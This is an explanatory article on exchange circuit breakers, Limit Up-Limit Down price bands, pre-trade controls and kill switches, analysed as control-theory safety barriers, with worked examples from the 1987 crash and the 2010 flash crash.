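# Market circuit breakers and interacting trading algorithms as a test of safety guarantees under unmodeled dynamics

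## What does it mean for a safety limit to hold in a market nobody can fully model?

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading in a security or a whole market when a price or index moves past a set threshold. It is one of several hard limits that exchanges and brokers place on automated trading. A price band is a range around a recent price of the security, called the reference price. The band moves with the reference price, and the venue will not execute trades outside it. Position limits cap how much one trader may hold. A pre-trade control automatically checks each order before it reaches the market, and a kill switch cancels a trader's open orders and blocks new ones.

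Engineers who build aircraft, cars and robots also rely on hard limits, and they can use control theory, the mathematics of steering such systems, to prove that a system will never cross one. The proof starts from a model of how the system moves. Such a model is harder to rely on in a market, because trading programs react to one another and together can produce behaviour that no participant modeled. This happened in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, and in 2012 at the trading firm Knight Capital, whose software sent out a flood of orders that nobody intended. AI trading agents, which rely on a learned model and choose their own actions instead of following fixed rules, raise the same difficulty. A certificate for such an agent states a guarantee and the assumptions under which it holds, and those assumptions have to include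 something about the surrounding market.

### Orders, traders and linked markets

An exchange keeps an order book for each security, a list of the open offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits in the book until somebody takes it. A market order sets no price and trades immediately against the best offers. A big enough market order uses up those offers and moves on to worse ones, which is how heavy selling pushes a price down. Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. It consists largely of limit orders, which traders can withdraw, so it can shrink just when many people need it.

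Market makers offer to buy a little below the going price and sell a little above it, and they profit from the difference. They rarely want to hold a large position for long. Trading algorithms, programs that decide the timing, price and size of orders, now do much of this work. High-frequency traders are firms whose algorithms place orders within tiny fractions of a second, though the term has no precise legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). The *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), says that trading algorithms improve liquidity in normal conditions but that some kinds of algorithmic trading may make periods of stress worse.

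The same shares also trade indirectly. An index future is a contract that sets a price today for a share index, such as the S&P 500, at a later date. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of securities, often those of an index, and its own shares trade on an exchange throughout the day. The future, the fund and the underlying shares represent nearly the same thing, so arbitrage keeps their prices close. When the future is cheap relative to the shares, traders buy the future and sell the shares to profit from the difference. Their trades raise the price of the future and lower the price of the shares until the gap closes. This also spreads selling from one market to the other.

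### The crash of 1987 and the case for a pause

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent on the worst day of the 1929 crash. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms to find out what had happened. Its 1988 report, usually called the Brady Report after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, found that US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value over the four trading days ending that Monday, although only 3 percent of all shares changed hands.

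Bad trade figures and a proposed tax law started the decline, and then a safeguard called portfolio insurance sped it up. As prices fall, an institution using this strategy sells shares or index futures by formula, at any price, to cap the loss on its portfolio. On October 19, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock. In the futures market, three insurers sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion, and arbitrage passed that selling on to the stock market. Other institutions expected more of this selling and sold ahead of it, which pushed prices down further and set off the formulas again.

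In its plan, each insurer assumed that the market could absorb its sales. That may well be true when one insurer sells on an ordinary day, but it was false when several sold on the same day. The Task Force called this mistake an "illusion of liquidity".

The Task Force's remedy included circuit breakers, a term it used for price limits and position limits as well as halts. It argued that a pause gives firms time to settle up and check that everyone is solvent. A pause also lets exchanges publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which may attract buyers who think the shares have become cheap. The Task Force also argued that circuit breakers change how traders plan long before any halt. If investors know the rule in advance, they are less likely to believe that they can sell huge amounts in a short time, so fewer of them should build a strategy on that belief.

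The Task Force conceded that halts hinder trading and hedging and can lock investors into positions they want to leave, but it argued that a market in free fall halts anyway, in a disorderly way. In October 1987, order systems clogged, communication lines jammed and some market makers stopped responding. From midday on October 19, arbitrageurs could no longer use the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system. This made it harder to sell shares by program, which may have looked like a relief from the stock market's side. But the arbitrageurs had also been buying futures, and without them futures fell to a discount against the shares, which put fresh pressure on share prices. The Task Force therefore wanted the stock, futures and options markets to plan halts together.

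The markets adopted coordinated halts in 1988. Ten years later, the staff of the Working Group, a committee of US financial regulators, described the purpose of these halts in much the same terms. Orderly, planned halts were meant to replace the improvised and destabilizing ones that can occur when liquidity runs out.

### Forward invariance

Control theory describes a system by its state, a list of the numbers that matter. For a car, these might be position, heading and speed; for a trader, they might be holdings, cash and current prices. The safe set is the set of states that a safeguard must keep the system in. This set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it at all later times. A barrier function, usually written h, is a function of the state that is nonnegative inside the safe set and negative outside it.

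Nobody can check every path that a system might take. The attraction of a barrier function, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain, is that a condition on individual states does the job of a condition on whole paths. The mathematician Nagumo found the basic version in the 1940s. Given some smoothness, a set is invariant if and only if h is never decreasing at the set's edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, follow the idea from there to its modern form, which applies everywhere in the set. In the simplest case the condition reads

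dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. So h may fall, but no faster than in proportion to what is left of it. Deep inside the safe set the system can move almost as it likes, and at the edge the permitted rate of approach is zero.

*Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom, 2021) gives a short proof that this condition suffices. The condition implies that h · e^(αt) never decreases, so h at time t is at least h(0) · e^(−αt). If h starts out nonnegative, it can approach zero but never fall below it.

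Computers act in steps, so a discrete version is often handier:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now), with γ greater than 0 and at most 1.

*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues, 2026) uses it to keep a robot inside a patch of free floor. The number γ limits how quickly the system may approach the edge, and a small γ makes it slow down sooner. If the system starts in the safe set and every step satisfies the condition, it is in the safe set at every step. The two versions agree when 1 − γ = e^(−αΔt), where Δt is the time between steps.

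Suppose a trader may hold at most 1,000 shares and now holds 600. The room left under the limit, h, is 400. If γ is 0.25, h must be at least 0.75 × 400 = 300 at the next step, so the trader may buy at most 100 shares. If it buys all 100, it can buy at most 75 at the following step and 56 at the one after that. The holding approaches 1,000 but never exceeds it. If γ is 1, h only has to stay nonnegative, so the trader could buy all 400 shares at once, as it could under an ordinary position limit.

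A safety filter blocks or alters any action that would break the barrier condition. If the trading algorithm in the example proposes to buy 250 shares, the filter cuts the order to 100. Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback that keeps the system safe, and a rule for switching or adjusting between them. In Ames and colleagues' design, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the one proposed, so it leaves a harmless action unchanged.

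All this assumes that every state in the safe set offers at least one action that satisfies the condition. A trader can always meet the share limit by buying nothing, but a limit on losses is much harder. In Wang and colleagues' example of a small vehicle on a race track, the region from which the vehicle can still stay on the track shrinks inward from the boundary as speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn. For a trader, the counterpart of speed is the size of a position relative to the available liquidity. A fund that must never lose more than 10 percent, and that needs an hour to sell its holdings, has to start selling well before the loss reaches 10 percent. How long before depends on what prices do during that hour. A smaller problem is that the discrete version covers only the moments at which the filter checks. Wang and colleagues warn that designers must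 also consider what happens between checks, which matters in an electronic market because a great many trades can occur within one second.

### Unmodeled dynamics

Let x stand for the part of the state that the model contains, and z for everything else that influences it. A designer works with the model

dx/dt = f(x, u)

where u is the action. The real system moves according to

dx/dt = F(x, z, u) and dz/dt = G(x, z, u).

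Unmodeled dynamics are behaviour caused by z, the variables or feedback between variables that the model behind the guarantee leaves out. The filter calculates the rate of change of h from f, but the actual rate follows F, so the calculation has an error that depends on z. This error does little harm far inside the safe set, where h has a long way to fall, but at the edge h has no room to fall, and an error in the wrong direction takes the system out of the set.

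Seiler and colleagues show that a small unmodeled delay can break a safety guarantee. In their simulation, a point mass moves across a plane toward a circular obstacle, and a barrier-type filter steers it around without contact. When they delay the commands by 0.13 seconds, the mass clips the obstacle's edge, and the filter's commands begin to oscillate while it is intervening. Longer delays make the violations worse. The filter's arithmetic is correct in every run, but its model does not include the delay.

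The effect of a delay of this kind depends on the commands the controller has already sent, whereas a gust of wind blows regardless of what the controller does. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) showed that when disturbances have a small enough fixed bound, the system settles within a somewhat larger set. Errors that depend on the controller's own actions need more careful treatment. The standard guarantee also requires exact knowledge of the state x, as *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out, but real controllers usually have only an estimate.

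A guarantee that limits trading losses can depend on a model of the market. The trading agent in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a barrier function for drawdown, the percentage by which a portfolio has fallen from its highest value. The function h is the maximum permitted drawdown minus the current drawdown. To test an action, the filter needs the portfolio's value at the next step, which nobody knows, so it uses a cautious forecast, the average of recent returns minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Recent returns are therefore its only substitute for z. Suppose the portfolio has fallen from a peak of 100 to 95 and the limit is 10 percent. If the forecast allows for a further fall of 3 percent, the predicted value is about 92 and the filter does not change the holdings. If prices then drop 8 percent, the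 portfolio falls to 87.4 and breaks the limit.

In a market, z is very large and mostly private. It includes other traders' holdings, the rules inside their programs, and the orders they will send if the price reaches a certain level. It responds to u, since one firm's sale changes the price that every other program takes as input. The biggest difference from robots is that z also responds to the safeguard, whereas an obstacle stays where it is whether or not the robot has a filter. Halt thresholds are public, and traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes. If enough of them do, prices move faster toward the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect.

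The portfolio insurers of 1987 ran into both kinds of response. Each had a limit on losses and a model in which selling was always possible. For any one insurer, z included the other insurers, who were selling by similar formulas, and the institutions that anticipated those sales. The harm also depended on the safeguard's action, which was to sell into a falling market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) offers a modern comparison from simulations with hundreds of trading agents that run on language models. Hard limits on losses kept those agents from amplifying price shocks. The paper attributes this partly to the design of the limits, which stop an agent from trading but do not sell its holdings.

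### Reading market rules as barriers

Describing circuit breakers and position limits as barrier functions is an interpretation, since exchanges did not design them that way. The halts of 1988 came from a commission's analysis of a crash, decades before the modern barrier condition. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics* (van Wijk, 2023) still described finance as a field that had yet to use control barrier functions. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) has since combined the discrete condition above with caps on trading to build a safety filter for a program that hedges options. The filter's guarantee of forward invariance holds when the mismatch between model and market stays within a bound. The filter was tested in synthetic markets, and such tests do not establish how large the mismatch gets in a real crash.

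The interpretation is useful because it makes us ask which quantity a safeguard keeps within bounds, what it assumes about how that quantity moves, and what it can do when that quantity nears its limit. Answers are often missing, even for the newest systems. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) holds that trading agents need limits outside the model, such as exposure checks, position limits and kill switches, but finds that the research literature often mentions these in passing and rarely specifies them in enough detail to reproduce.

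For each limit in the episodes of 2010, 2012 and since, we can ask whether it held and, if not, whether the enforcement, the model or the choice of limit was at fault. Enforcement fails when the check does not run or runs on bad records. If reports of completed purchases stop reaching the trader with the 1,000-share limit, the recorded holding stays at 600 and the filter keeps allowing 100 shares a step. After five steps the trader owns 1,100. The model fails when the check runs properly but the market does something the calculation left out, as with the 8 percent drop in the drawdown example.

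A badly chosen limit can cause trouble even when everything else works. The 1988 circuit breakers set their thresholds in index points. A 250-point fall in the Dow would stop trading, and a 400-point fall would stop it for longer. At the close on October 19, 1987, 250 points was about 14 percent of the index. By 1996 the Dow had risen so far that a 4.1 percent decline would have triggered the first halt, according to *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* in the Los Angeles Times. The SEC was asking exchanges to loosen the rule before it stopped trading on a merely bad day.

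## What exactly does each safeguard keep within bounds?

US exchanges now set their halts and price bands as percentages of a recent price, so the thresholds no longer go out of date as the 1988 ones did. But when the recent price falls, the limit falls with it. Each safeguard is in effect an algorithm that tracks a number, acts when that number crosses a threshold, and usually has a rule for starting again.

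The safeguards also act at different times. A broker's pre-trade control keeps a customer within a limit by rejecting any order that would exceed it. A market-wide halt begins only after the index has fallen past its threshold. A rule that acts only after the system has left a set cannot make that set forward invariant. It can only guarantee something about what follows, such as 15 minutes without trading.

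Most of the current rules came after the flash crash of May 6, 2010. The SEC adopted its requirement for pre-trade controls, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Pauses in single stocks also started in 2010, as a pilot. According to the SEC, the exchanges filed a plan in April 2011 to replace these pauses with price bands, which began operating on April 8, 2013. Market-wide halts already existed, but the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change Amending Exchange Rule 80B* (2011) describes a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) proposal to base them on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow and lower the triggers from 10, 20 and 30 percent to 7, 13 and 20 percent. Stop Logic, a safeguard at the futures exchange CME, is older than the flash crash and paused trading for five seconds that day. Kill switches have no single starting date because brokers and exchanges built their own at different times.

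### Market-wide halts

The current rule measures how far the S&P 500 has fallen from its close on the previous trading day. According to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), a fall of 7 percent (Level 1) or 13 percent (Level 2) between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. stops trading in all stocks for at least 15 minutes. A fall of 20 percent (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day. The NYSE's options markets also halt, and any options trade executed after the trigger is void.

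Trading in each stock restarts with an auction, which collects orders and executes them together at one price. Traders can enter and cancel orders for the auction during the halt. For a stock listed on the NYSE itself, its assigned market maker may run the auction by hand, so some stocks reopen later than others. On NYSE Arca, a sister exchange, the auction is automatic and goes ahead only if the price falls within limits called collars. Otherwise, the exchange widens the collars and tries again five minutes later. A stock that has not reopened by 3:50 p.m. waits for the closing auction.

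The invariant is that if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., nobody trades for the next 15 minutes. The rule doesn't limit how far the index can fall. If the index closed yesterday at 5,000, the thresholds for Levels 1, 2 and 3 are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. Levels 1 and 2 can each occur only once a day, so after a halt at 4,650 the index can fall almost to 4,350 before trading stops again. After 3:25 p.m. only Level 3 remains, so the index could drop from 5,000 to just above 4,000 in the last 35 minutes without a halt.

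The thresholds also reset every night. If the index falls 6.9 percent on each of three consecutive days, it loses 19.3 percent and never triggers a halt. In November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent in one day (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*), about half of what a Level 1 halt requires. The index also slid more than 10 percent below its record that month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*), but the thresholds don't depend on the distance from a record.

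### Limit Up-Limit Down

An index can hold steady while one of its stocks collapses, so single stocks have their own safeguard, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), a plan that all US stock exchanges operate jointly. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the plan's current text.

A central data processor calculates a reference price for each stock, which is the average price of its trades over the preceding five minutes. It sets price bands at a fixed percentage above and below the reference price. The processor recalculates the average continuously but publishes a new reference price only when the average has moved at least 1 percent from the old one, and each reference price stays in effect for at least 30 seconds.

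The percentage depends on the stock. Tier 1 consists of the stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes, plus exchange-traded products (mostly funds) that trade more than $2 million a day. Nearly everything else is in Tier 2.

| Price at the previous close | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is smaller | 75% or $0.15, whichever is smaller |

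The bands double in width in the last 25 minutes of the day, except for Tier 2 stocks above $3. Tier 2 products that multiply an index's daily return get a band widened by the same factor.

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $100 and a lower band of $95, and heavy selling begins. Trading venues must have procedures to prevent trades below $95, so sellers who would accept less have to queue at that price. If the lowest offer across all exchanges is $95 and no buyer is bidding that much, the stock enters a limit state. The processor freezes the bands and a 15-second clock starts. If buyers take all the shares offered at $95 or the sellers cancel their offers before the clock runs out, the limit state ends and the processor calculates new bands. If any of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the listing exchange must declare a trading pause.

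The pause lasts at least five minutes, during which traders can post bids and offers but can't trade on any exchange. The listing exchange then tries to reopen the stock with an auction, and the auction price becomes the next reference price. If a technical fault prevents the auction, the next reference price is the band where trading got stuck, $95 in this case, and the bands are three times as wide for the first 30 seconds. If the stock is still paused ten minutes before the market closes, it stays paused until the closing auction.

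LULD therefore contains both kinds of safeguard. The band blocks a trade before it happens, and the pause reacts to a queue that has already formed. With p for the price of a trade and R for the reference price, the band enforces

0.95 · R ≤ p ≤ 1.05 · R

for a Tier 1 stock above $3 during most of the day. In the language of barrier functions, h is the distance from p to the nearer band. The rule corresponds to γ = 1, so a trade can go straight to the edge without slowing down on the way.

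The listing exchange's opening, reopening and closing auctions can take place outside the bands, as can certain trades that do not update the last sale price. Auctions are deliberately exempt so that a stock whose value really has dropped by a third can reach its new price, but this means that a pause at $95 can end with a reopening well below $95. The legal duty is also slightly weaker than the inequality, because it requires venues to have written procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent trades outside the bands. The inequality also depends on R being accurate, and faulty bands have themselves triggered pauses.

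### What the bands leave free

A price band limits the prices of trades, but it does not oblige anybody to trade. Suppose the reference price is $100, the lower band is $95, the highest bid is $94.50 and the lowest offer is $96. Nobody may sell to the bidder at $94.50, because that is below the band. The lowest offer is not at $95, so the stock is not in a limit state and the 15-second clock does not start. Under the plan, this is a straddle state. The listing exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal, but it is not required to. A holder who needs to sell immediately has no buyer, even though every rule is working as written.

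The bands also do not track what a share is worth. If bad news justifies a price of $70, the band at $95 delays the correction, and anyone who buys at $95 in the meantime has overpaid. If a program dumps shares for no good reason, the same band protects sellers who would otherwise have sold at $80. The processor cannot distinguish these cases because its only inputs are trades and quotes.

The width of the band is a compromise between the two, and the exchanges have disagreed with their regulator about it. In *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, Jarkowski (2023) asked the SEC on the exchanges' behalf to move nearly all exchange-traded products into Tier 1. Jarkowski concedes that the $2 million dividing line came from the 2010 pilot, which regulators needed too quickly for anyone to study the line properly, and that the exchanges did no further analysis when they adopted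 LULD.

The exchanges then examined trading from late 2019 to mid-2021. Bands of 5 percent instead of 10 would have blocked trades worth at least $36.8 million in Tier 2 products, and possibly as much as $711.1 million. In most of these cases the price had reverted five or ten minutes later, which suggests that the traders had hit a temporary gap in liquidity. Products that moved into Tier 1 also had fewer pauses afterwards, but few products had moved, and this evidence is described in the letter as thin. The SEC rejected the proposal in its *Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2024), so the threshold is still $2 million. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the operators' own review, found no need to recalibrate the bands.

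### How far a moving band can travel

The biggest gap has nothing to do with the width. Take the Tier 1 stock at $100 again, with its lower band at $95. The price drops 4 percent, to $96, and stays there. Five minutes later all the trades in the average are at $96, so the reference price has caught up and the lower band is about $91.20. The price drops another 4 percent, to $92.16, which is again inside the band. If this keeps happening, the price goes

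100 → 96 → 92.16 → 88.47 → 84.93 → 81.54 → 78.28

The six drops take 25 minutes from first to last. The stock has lost 21.7 percent, but it has never touched a band, entered a limit state or paused. Somebody who held 1,000 shares has lost about $21,700.

The reference price moves only when the average has changed by at least 1 percent, so it can lag slightly behind. Even with this lag, the band allows the next trade, which is at 96 percent of the current price. The reference price is at most about 1.01 times the current price, so the lower band is at most 95.96 percent of the current price.

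A steady decline can also stay within the bands. Suppose the price falls by 1.5 percent a minute and trades arrive evenly. The five-minute average is then always about 4 percent above the current price, so the price stays just above the lower band. At that rate the price halves in about 46 minutes.

This is possible because the inequality restricts p only relative to R. The pairs (p, R) that satisfy it form a wedge that extends down to zero and includes both (100, 100) and (50, 50). Since R is an average of recent values of p, a run of permitted trades can lower both together. The set is forward invariant under the covered trades, but it is much larger than the set where the price is within 5 percent of where it started.

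LULD mostly limits how fast a price can move. That is a reasonable goal after a crash that lasted minutes, because a slower fall gives people time to look at the price and decide whether to buy. But a 5 percent band does not limit a trader's loss to 5 percent.

### Fixed bands at night

A fixed price band gives a stronger guarantee than a moving one, and US exchanges are about to use fixed bands overnight. Several exchanges plan to trade almost around the clock, but LULD's moving bands cover only regular hours. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved separate bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which the exchanges expect to start on December 6, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026), the NYSE's chief product officer confirmed on December 4 that its planned overnight session will have these bands.

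The overnight rule uses two reference prices, the official close and the last ordinary trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 percent below the smaller of the two, and the upper band is 20 percent above the larger. If a stock closes at $100 and slips to $90 by 7:45 p.m. after a poor earnings report, it can trade between $72 and $120 all night. In the example of the six drops, with both reference prices at $100, a fixed floor at $80 would have allowed the fifth drop, to $81.54, and blocked the sixth.

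However, for a stock that closes at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from its reference price. A $5 stock can therefore trade anywhere from $2 to $8, and a $2.50 stock has no effective floor because its calculated lower band is below zero.

When a stock's price reaches an overnight band, venues refuse trades beyond the band instead of pausing trading, though the listing exchange can halt the stock until the session ends. The exchanges chose this because they doubted that enough traders would be awake for a proper reopening auction. They remove the bands at 4 a.m. because companies often publish results before the market opens, and removing them lets prices move in response.

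The fixed bands are also temporary. For 2027 the exchanges expect to propose bands that slide when trading gets stuck at the edge, leaving no absolute limit on the price. This would make it easier for prices to follow real news and would bring back the wedge.

### Pauses on futures exchanges

Futures exchanges rely more on very short pauses. CME Group runs Globex, the electronic platform where the main S&P 500 futures trade. Its Stop Logic safeguard addresses feedback among stop orders. A stop order becomes active only when the price reaches a level the trader has chosen. Many traders use stop orders to sell if the price falls. In a thin market, the first such sale can push the price down to the next trader's level, triggering another sale, and so on.

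Before Globex executes a batch of triggered stop orders, it calculates how far they would move the price. If they would move it more than a preset distance, the platform stops matching orders for some seconds but continues to accept them, which gives buyers a chance to come in. The exchange can make this calculation because it holds the whole order book. The calculation is a one-step forecast, like the one in a safety filter, and is exact for the orders already in the book but leaves out those that have not arrived yet. The check applies only to stop orders, so a program that pushes the price down with ordinary sales does not set it off.

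Velocity Logic covers price moves from any cause. GME's *Velocity Logic* describes the same function for the Gulf Mercantile Exchange's Oman crude oil contract, where the trigger is a move of a set number of points within a set time. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* adds that traders can submit, change and cancel ordinary orders while the market is in its reserved state, but cannot send mass quotes, the bulk quotes with which market makers cover many contracts at once. In linked markets the platform also cancels existing mass quotes, so the pause initially removes some of the liquidity it is meant to attract.

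For slower moves CME has dynamic circuit breakers, which, as CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* explains, cap how far a contract may move within a set interval, usually an hour. The allowed distance is typically a percentage of the previous day's settlement price. CME Group's *What are Dynamic Circuit Breakers?* gives the interval as a 60-minute window and the halt as two minutes, or five seconds near the close. If H is the highest price in the window and v the allowed distance, the lower limit is

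p ≥ H − v

H is a maximum, whereas LULD uses an average, so a slow decline does not lower H until an hour has passed. Suppose a futures contract starts at 100, v is 10, and the price makes the same 4 percent drops every five minutes. The third drop, to 88.47, would break the limit at 90 and cause a halt. But the window restarts after each halt, so if the contract reopens at 90, it can fall to 80 before the next one. The rule therefore limits the price move within each window, but not the total move across several halts.

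Stock index futures also have a fixed limit. NBC Miami reported that outside US trading hours, S&P 500 futures cannot fall more than 7 percent, and that once they reach that limit, no trades occur until someone is willing to buy at the limit price. Like the overnight stock bands, this limit bounds the price for the session but doesn't guarantee that anyone can sell.

### Pre-trade controls

Rule 15c3-5 applies to single orders before they reach any market. It covers brokers with market access, meaning those that can send orders directly to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a trading venue that is not registered as an exchange. They must apply the controls to their customers' orders and to their own. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires systems that reject an order if it

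- would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold,
- falls outside set limits on price or size, either by itself or together with others over a short period,
- looks like a duplicate,
- breaks a rule that traders must satisfy before entering an order, or
- concerns a security that the trader may not trade.

Brokers must also restrict the system to authorized people and send immediate reports of executed trades to their surveillance staff. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, so it cannot rely on a fast-trading customer to check itself.

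The credit check enforces

exposure so far + value of the new order ≤ threshold.

If the threshold is $10 million and the customer's orders so far total $9.8 million, the check allows an order for $150,000 but blocks one for $300,000. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, advises brokers to count orders entered, not just orders executed, because a trading program can build up exposure very quickly. This makes the check conservative, since many of those orders will never trade.

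The broker's exposure check comes closest of these safeguards to what control theorists call forward invariance. The broker knows the order's size and rough price, and doesn't need to predict what other traders will do. If the broker counts exposure correctly and checks every order, the customer cannot exceed the threshold by sending orders.

But the rule contains no numbers. Each broker sets its own thresholds, and a threshold set too high blocks nothing. The check also limits a customer's exposure, not its losses. A customer who buys $10 million of shares within the threshold loses $3 million if the shares fall 30 percent. A firm that trades through five brokers, each with a $10 million threshold, can build up $50 million of exposure. And the rule doesn't prevent a thousand customers, all within their limits, from selling at once, as the portfolio insurers did on a smaller scale in 1987.

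The checks on price and size have a different weakness. A cap of 5,000 shares per order stops a typing error that turns 5,000 into 500,000, but not a faulty program that sends a 5,000-share order a hundred times. The rule addresses this by referring to short periods and duplicate orders, but the broker has to define what counts as either, and many legitimate algorithms split a large trade into identical small orders.

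The checks on brokers' controls are mostly procedural. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, describes periodic testing as the basis for this certification.

### Kill switches

A kill switch is for problems that the other controls fail to stop. It blocks new orders until somebody lifts the block. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention kill switches by name, but FINRA's *Market Access* asks highly automated brokers which controls of this kind they have for a trading algorithm that does not work as intended.

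A broker's kill switch stops orders before they leave the broker's systems. An exchange's kill switch rejects orders when they arrive, so it can still work if the broker's software has failed. But it covers only that exchange, so a program that trades on ten exchanges has to be shut off at all ten.

The invariant is that, once the switch has taken effect, the trader has no open orders and can add none, so the number of shares it holds stays constant. The switch does not limit what the trader does before that moment. If a program sends 500 orders a second and the staff need 40 seconds to notice the problem and agree to act, it sends 20,000 orders in that time. An automatic trigger is faster, but somebody has to choose a threshold that distinguishes a faulty program from a busy one.

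The switch doesn't limit the trader's loss either, before or after it triggers. A trader left with 50,000 shares at $20 loses $100,000 if the price falls 10 percent, and the block prevents it from selling them. The switch can also leave a position unhedged. If it triggers after a program has bought shares but before it has sold futures against them, the program is stuck with a position it would have held for only a fraction of a second. If the trader is a market maker, the switch also removes its bids and offers from the order book, leaving less liquidity for everyone else.

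## How did working algorithms produce the flash crash of May 6, 2010?

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the automated systems of many trading firms paused within minutes of one another, and their bids and offers disappeared from the order books. These systems were working as designed. A program that had been selling index futures since 2:32 p.m. also followed its instructions throughout the crash.

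The official account is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. They released it on September 30, 2010, following preliminary findings in May (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). Economists have since used more detailed data to dispute parts of the report.

### A program that sold a fixed share of the volume

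Share prices had been falling all day on worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 that trades only on CME's Globex platform. The staffs did not name the seller. News organizations widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010).

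*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the joint report's description of the seller's program, which aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Tying sales to volume is sensible because heavy trading usually means that there are many buyers, so a seller can sell more without moving the price much. But the staffs found that the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using methods that also took account of price and time. On May 6 it sold that many in about 20 minutes.

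High-frequency traders and other short-term traders were among the first buyers. So were arbitrageurs, who passed the selling on to the stock market by buying E-minis and selling the underlying shares or SPY, the largest exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500. The high-frequency traders did not want to keep their E-minis and soon began selling too. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell about 3 percent.

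Then the high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts back and forth. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes these figures from the joint report. The market looked extremely busy, but almost nobody was buying to hold. By 2:45:28 the order book contained bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the amount that morning, and the seller still had about 40,000 left to sell.

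### How volume can feed on itself

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why a limit of 9 percent can fail to limit the selling.

Suppose that other people trade F contracts a minute for reasons of their own. The seller sends 9 percent of last minute's total volume, and short-term traders then resell each of those contracts k times within the minute. If V(t) is the total volume in minute t, then

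V(t) = F + 0.09 · (1 + k) · V(t − 1)

The number 0.09(1 + k) is the feedback gain, the fraction of last minute's volume that comes back as new volume this minute. If the gain is below 1, the volume settles at

V = F / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

With k = 4, the gain is 0.45 and the volume settles near 1.8F. If k exceeds about 10.1, the gain is above 1 and the volume keeps growing until the seller runs out of contracts. The table uses an F of 10,000 contracts a minute and the same volume for the minute before the sale began.

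| Resales of each contract (k) | Feedback gain | Volume per minute settles near | Minutes needed to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 11,000 | 76 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 18,200 | 47 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 52,600 | 21 |
| 12 | 1.17 | no limit | 10 |

In every row the seller sends exactly 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, as the rule requires, but the time it takes to sell $4.1 billion of futures drops from over an hour to ten minutes. Like the moving price bands, the limit on selling moves with the trading, because the seller's own trades help to raise the volume that sets it.

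The seller's rule treats volume as independent of the seller. The value of k depends on how other firms' programs respond to the sale, so it belongs to z, the part of the world that the rule doesn't model.

The model leaves out prices, and k would not stay constant in a real market. Nobody has measured k for May 6, but 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, at 9 percent of volume, correspond to total trading of about 30,000 contracts a minute. The staffs concluded that high volume is a poor sign of liquidity when prices are moving fast.

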